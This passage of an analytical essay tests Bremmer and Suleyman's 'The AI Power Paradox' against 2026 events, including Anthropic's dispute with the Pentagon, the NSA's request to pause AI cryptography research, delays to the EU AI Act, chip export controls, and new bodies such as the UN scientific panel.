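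On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

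Anthropic's power in the dispute came partly from its right to refuse the Pentagon's terms for using Claude, which the Pentagon did not get. It also came from the military's dependence on the model. Segal points out that Claude was supporting operations in Iran when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk. The 180-day period ended on 2 September, but nine days later Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the military had still not finished moving those workloads. The appeals court addressed another kind of power, the company's ability to change how its model behaves. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might do this in future, and the possibility alone may be enough to concern a military planner.

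The Pentagon's power over Anthropic came first from its other suppliers. Google, OpenAI and xAI held contracts the same size as Anthropic's, so the Pentagon could stop using Claude and still have frontier AI. If Anthropic had been the only company with such a model, the ban would have hurt the military far more. Competition between AI companies therefore helps the state, and a single company with a long lead would be much harder to punish.

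The government could also damage Anthropic's business with other customers. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, far more than the $200 million contract, and hurt its reputation before a planned stock market listing. Its main protection was the courts, which are part of the state. The dispute shows that an AI company can refuse a powerful government's demand and survive, though with heavy losses. It fits poorly with the essay's prediction that private businesses would largely determine AI's course whatever policymakers did.

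### The NSA and code-breaking research

In 2026, while testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They told the US government. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. The discoveries illustrate the gap in understanding that Bremmer and Suleyman described, because they came from models that nobody outside the companies could use, and the government depended on the companies to report them.

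The National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-breaking agency, then asked the companies to pause AI-powered cryptography research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all did so, according to two unnamed people quoted in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story. Google's work nearly stopped in November, and one of the two said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied.

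The joint statement lists measures such as restricting access to the findings and adding safeguards to stop models helping with new attacks, but it does not mention a pause. It also describes close consultation with the government about what to disclose and when. It endorses the argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests that the companies had doubts about any long halt.

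The NSA is considering further measures, including security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work and a first look for the agency at important findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption, which he called a special case.

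VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he compared the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. He did not name the models or say why the government had objected. If he is right, US officials have been shaping frontier AI before the public sees it, and AI is developing much less "outside government" than Bremmer and Suleyman expected. The state would also be exercising this power with as little public accountability as the companies Bremmer criticised.

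The NSA can have this influence because the research is concentrated in a few American companies. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the agency's effort would fail because foreign AI companies would be free to do research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The US government had already tried to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs in the 1990s and failed.

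A pause can still help if it gives defenders time to replace vulnerable encryption before others find the same weaknesses. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have known about the weaknesses longer than almost anyone, plan to finish moving their systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027.

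## Why the authors thought existing governance models would fail

In the disputes over Claude and code-breaking, US officials dealt with a few American companies through contracts, a blacklist and private requests. In *The AI Power Paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman considered the more formal tools of laws, pledges, treaties and export controls. They expected each to fail against AI, for different reasons.

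### Slow laws and weak pledges

Bremmer and Suleyman thought legislation was too slow. They wrote that the EU had needed a decade or more to regulate internet platforms, and that the United States had still not fully done so. They expected models to have "advanced beyond recognition" by 2026, when the EU's AI Act would apply in full. In their IMF article they added that rules passed today might not be relevant in a few months. The Act's history gives them some support, since the European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models and lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations.

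The Act's duties for "high-risk" AI, meaning systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from the EU's member governments, an amendment has since moved them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products. Kinniment and colleagues reported that METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks models can handle, doubles every 3.6 months. If that trend holds, the horizon will double about 4.4 times during the first delay of sixteen months, and models will handle tasks about 22 times as long when the duties begin as on the original date.

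That figure depends heavily on the rate. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel that put the doubling time for software tasks at roughly four to seven months, which gives growth of between 5-fold and 16-fold over sixteen months. There are also doubts about how closely METR's tasks resemble real work, and a model that can do a task 22 times as long is not 22 times as dangerous. The postponed duties mainly cover systems such as a recruiter's CV filter, which may hardly change in sixteen months, rather than frontier models. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendment left them in place.

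In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards and on member states that had been slow to set up the bodies that would supervise and certify AI systems. This supports the view that public institutions are slow, but it is little evidence that AI outran the law, because the standards and bodies would have been just as late if AI had not advanced. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complained that the EU had only given itself more time. Her main objection, though, is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which faster enforcement would not fix.

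The same amendment shows that the EU can act quickly. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Lawmakers added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent after a scandal involving xAI's chatbot Grok, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The ban has applied since 2 December.

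The ban's wording also addresses part of the complaint about speed. It covers systems built to make such images and any system that foreseeably produces them and lacks adequate safeguards. Adequacy depends on the state of the art, so the rule can become stricter as safeguards improve, without a new vote. Fast progress is a bigger problem for rules that describe a technology than for rules that describe a harm, and Bremmer and Suleyman gave this difference little weight.

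Voluntary pledges are quicker to make than laws, but nobody can enforce them. In July 2023, seven AI developers, including Suleyman's Inflection, made safety pledges to the White House. Bremmer and Suleyman welcomed the pledges in their essay but said they were no substitute for binding rules. At the Council on Foreign Relations that September, Suleyman said the companies were already doing some of what they had promised, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses. Promising to continue an existing practice changes little, beyond making it more awkward to stop.

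Three years later the United States still relied on voluntary arrangements. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to the most advanced models before release, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. But the administration used export controls against Anthropic's Fable that same month, so it also had powers to compel companies.

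### Treaties, uranium and chips

Bremmer and Suleyman objected that treaties bind the wrong parties, because political leaders would be agreeing on rules for a technology they neither understood nor controlled. The essay therefore proposes that companies attend summits and sign any agreements on AI. Bremmer sounded less certain in PBS's *Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman on the Race to Regulate AI* (2023), an interview from the day the essay appeared. He said he did not know whether companies should sign treaties, but that leaving the job to governments alone would be "a road to ruin".

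A treaty can bind companies without their signatures, however. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states pass laws that require private chemical plants to declare certain activities and admit international inspectors. Governments need the industry's knowledge to write such rules well, but they can get it by consulting companies. Binding a company is harder when its home government will not pass the law, but the company's signature is unlikely to help much then, because somebody still has to enforce the agreement.

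Nuclear weapons treaties were the ones people most often wanted to copy for AI. A bomb requires scarce material that inspectors can track, and Bremmer said in the interview that basically only governments could get one, so the Americans and the Soviets could settle a good deal between themselves. AI models, by contrast, are easy to copy and belong to companies.

The contrast is strongest for a finished model, because training a new frontier model still takes huge numbers of specialised chips, housed in data centres that are hard to hide. Bremmer and Suleyman acknowledged this later in the essay when they suggested applying the monitoring methods of arms control to advanced chips and data centres.

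In October 2022 the United States had already restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. Bremmer and Suleyman thought such controls could at best affect who trains a model. Running a trained model takes far fewer chips, so a copy is useful to people who could never have built the original. This is right for someone who needs a few copies, but a state that wants to run millions of AI agents still needs a great many chips.

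The panel at the Council on Foreign Relations disagreed about the controls. Toner supported the limits on manufacturing equipment because they kept China dependent on American chips that Washington could later withhold. She worried that banning the chips themselves gave every country a reason to remove American technology from its supply chain. Bremmer thought the controls were useful for bargaining but a poor long-term strategy, because two economies that no longer depend on each other have less reason to avoid conflict.

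Suleyman called the controls "a declaration of economic war" but doubted that the first round would work. Nvidia had adapted a chip, the H800, to comply with the rules, and he expected Chinese companies to use it to train models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4. He was right, even though Washington banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023. DeepSeek used about 2,000 of the chips to train V3, which was released in December 2024 and matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on many tests.

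He also said that China had "no way" of training models several generations beyond GPT-4 in the medium term, because it could not replace the chips for at least five years. That forecast looks worse now that Chinese models trail American ones by months, though the controls may still account for part of the gap.

### The weakest link and the two rivals

Bremmer and Suleyman argued that the country, company or model with the weakest safeguards sets the level of AI safety for everyone, because a dangerous model could spread from there to the rest of the world. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Climate change is different, because a country that cuts its carbon emissions reduces warming a little whatever its neighbours do. The essay concludes that AI governance must have no gaps anywhere, and must cover every stage from chip production to final use.

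Taken literally, this would mean that all partial regulation is worthless, and no international regime has ever been watertight. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb, but the treaty helped keep the number of nuclear states small. Few countries can train a frontier model, so rules in the United States and China alone would cover most of the new capabilities. The damage from a leak also depends on defences. For example, a model that finds software flaws does less harm where people have already fixed them.

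The authors wanted governance to be both universal and fast, but these goals conflict. The more governments an agreement needs, the longer it takes to reach and the harder it is to amend.

Any such agreement would need the United States and China above all. Bremmer and Suleyman thought that each government feared the other's lead more than it feared AI. A pause looks like disarmament even to officials who take the dangers seriously, because the side that stops cannot be sure the other has too. Inspections could in principle reduce that doubt, as they did for nuclear missiles. But the same distrust is likely to hamper new institutions, including the ones Bremmer and Suleyman proposed, as much as old ones.

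In 2023, Bremmer was fairly hopeful that the United States and China would cooperate on AI. He pointed out on PBS that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit nuclear weapons despite having far less in common than Washington and Beijing, although he expected it to take "a few slaps in the face" before the latter two worked together on AI. In September he predicted that they would hold talks that included companies.

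American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This diplomacy did not last, and at the 2026 Munich Security Conference Ian Bremmer of GZERO Media reported seeing "literally zero trust" between the two countries on AI, with no governance framework and no coordination.

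### A new framework from old parts

Bremmer and Suleyman called their remedy technoprudentialism. It aims to contain AI's risks to global stability without stifling innovation, much as financial regulators try to prevent crises without stopping growth. They wanted governance to be precautionary, agile, inclusive, impermeable and targeted, and they proposed at least three bodies. A scientific panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change would establish the facts about AI and its risks. An arrangement drawing on arms control would restrain the race between the United States and China and slow the spread of dangerous systems. A Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, would respond to crises and have the authority to take down an extremely dangerous model that someone had put online.

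Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that all this meant "starting from scratch", but each body they proposed has a precedent from the twentieth or early twenty-first century. They acknowledged taking inspiration from older arrangements, so the contradiction is partly one of tone. It still weakens their claim that AI's properties make traditional models "hopelessly inadequate", because their proposals imply that some parts of those models work and others need changing. The part they had to invent, the power to take down a model, conflicts with what they wrote about models being copied, because a global board would have had as much trouble recalling a model as Meta had with Llama.

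Suleyman took a milder position six weeks after publication. When asked at the Council on Foreign Relations whether AI needed entirely new regulation, he said existing regimes could achieve a lot, since much of the worst conduct that AI might assist is already illegal. He thought new thinking was needed mainly for autonomy and self-improvement. He also praised the EU's approach as "very rigorous", though the essay had called regulatory efforts to date inadequate.

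Toner proposed starting with existing government agencies. She wanted the Federal Aviation Administration to handle AI in aircraft and the Food and Drug Administration to handle AI in medical devices, each with enough money and expertise. Lawmakers could then look for problems that no agency covered. She thought one bill or one agency for all AI problems was "never going to work", and Suleyman said he strongly agreed. Her approach suits AI used in a hospital or an airline better than a general-purpose model, which no single agency covers.

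Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, told the same meeting that Bremmer and Suleyman had failed to acknowledge earlier work on AI governance. He said they wrote as if governments had only started paying attention in 2023, when the G7, the G20 and the OECD had been working on it for almost a decade. *Foreign Affairs* would publish his letter in its next issue, he added. Suleyman apologised and jokingly blamed his co-author's research. Bremmer answered that he knew of the earlier work, but that heads of government had not treated AI as a priority until it began to affect the issues they spent their days on.

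Rotenberg's criticism is fair, and it matters because the essay argues for starting from scratch. The OECD's AI principles date from 2019, and the Council of Europe was drafting a binding AI treaty when the essay appeared. But the principles have no legal force, and the treaty, which opened for signature in 2024, exempts national security and lets states choose how to deal with private companies. This earlier work did not resolve the problems that most worried Bremmer and Suleyman.

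### Seats for companies

Suleyman's stake in the proposal to include companies in AI governance invites suspicion of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its regulator towards its own interests. Bremmer and Suleyman acknowledged this danger and proposed safeguards. Companies would not have a say in everything, and scientists, trade unions and civil society groups would also take part. Developers would have to show that their systems were safe, auditors would have direct access to important models, and states would always keep a final veto over policy.

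A veto gives a government weak protection against capture because companies can influence which proposals officials want to block, especially when those officials depend on the companies for information. Auditors who can test the models for themselves would do more to protect a government's independence, provided that the companies do not choose or pay them.

The financial model that Bremmer and Suleyman borrowed is stricter than their own about giving companies a seat. The Financial Stability Board's members are finance ministries, central banks, regulators and international financial bodies, and large commercial banks are not included. The 2008 crisis is also a warning about relying on companies' own assessments. The Basel II rules of 2004 had let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed against losses, and many turned out to have far too little.

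Suleyman had mixed interests in regulation, because audits and licensing would have cost his company, Inflection, money, while limits on open models would have hurt some of its competitors. Bremmer told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was "not super comfortable" with companies and governments governing together, and would have preferred another approach if he had thought there were ten years to get it right. He also worried that some of the talk about AI taking over the world was a performance meant to distract from things that companies did not want regulated.

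By 2026 companies had many of the places in governance talks that the essay had proposed. In June France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others to a working lunch with G7 leaders at Évian, which Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented. In July a new AI for Good Global Commission brought heads of state together with executives from companies including Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. But Bremmer and Suleyman had also wanted the rules to bind companies, and neither gathering produced binding limits on frontier models.

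*The Politics of Inevitability* (Schoemaker, 2026) describes a stronger proposal from Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Suleyman and now runs it. On 14 July, Hassabis proposed an American standards body that would check frontier models before they reached the US market. He modelled it on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the trade, so a similar body could do far more than a pledge, but it would depend for its income on the AI companies it examined.

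### The institutions of 2026

Of the three bodies in the essay, governments have built only the scientific panel. Bremmer was a rapporteur for the UN advisory body that recommended it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and presented its first report in July 2026. The panel warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, which is close to the essay's 2023 argument. Its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence.

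The report went to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 member states could take part, alongside companies, researchers and civil society. In written consultations beforehand, governments ranked building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests that many governments worry more about failing to get AI than about failing to control it, a problem the essay underplayed. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The UN has so far authorised only one more session, in May 2027.

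Ten days after the Geneva meeting, Xi opened a conference in Shanghai where China promoted its World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries, none of them Western, signed the agreement to establish it. Tanner and colleagues summarised a discussion whose participants thought the organization was more for show than a source of clear commitments. The United States leads a separate group, Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories by the summer and is meant to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Schoemaker argues that poorer states now have to choose between blocs whose rules others have written. The United States and China have no arms-control arrangement for AI, and nobody has set up a Geotechnology Stability Board.

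Bremmer's assessment has changed with these events. In November 2024, he wrote in *Artificial intelligence is rare bright spot for global governance* that the response to AI, in which he had taken part, was one of the fastest and most robust in living memory. He also described the politics of AI as positive-sum, because wide access to it need not threaten existing governments or companies. A year earlier, he and Suleyman had written that Washington and Beijing saw AI as zero-sum. Both descriptions can be right, because sharing the benefits of AI is easier to agree on than limiting its most powerful forms.

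By 31 August 2026, Bremmer's view, as GZERO Media summarised it, was that almost nobody was governing AI. His reasons were much the same as in 2023: political leaders lacked expertise, companies would not regulate themselves, and China showed no sign of pausing. He was now judging whether anyone could restrain the companies, rather than new agreements and institutions as in 2024. Even so, "almost nobody" is an overstatement, because the EU's duties on general-purpose models apply to American companies that sell there, and California has a law on reporting serious AI incidents.
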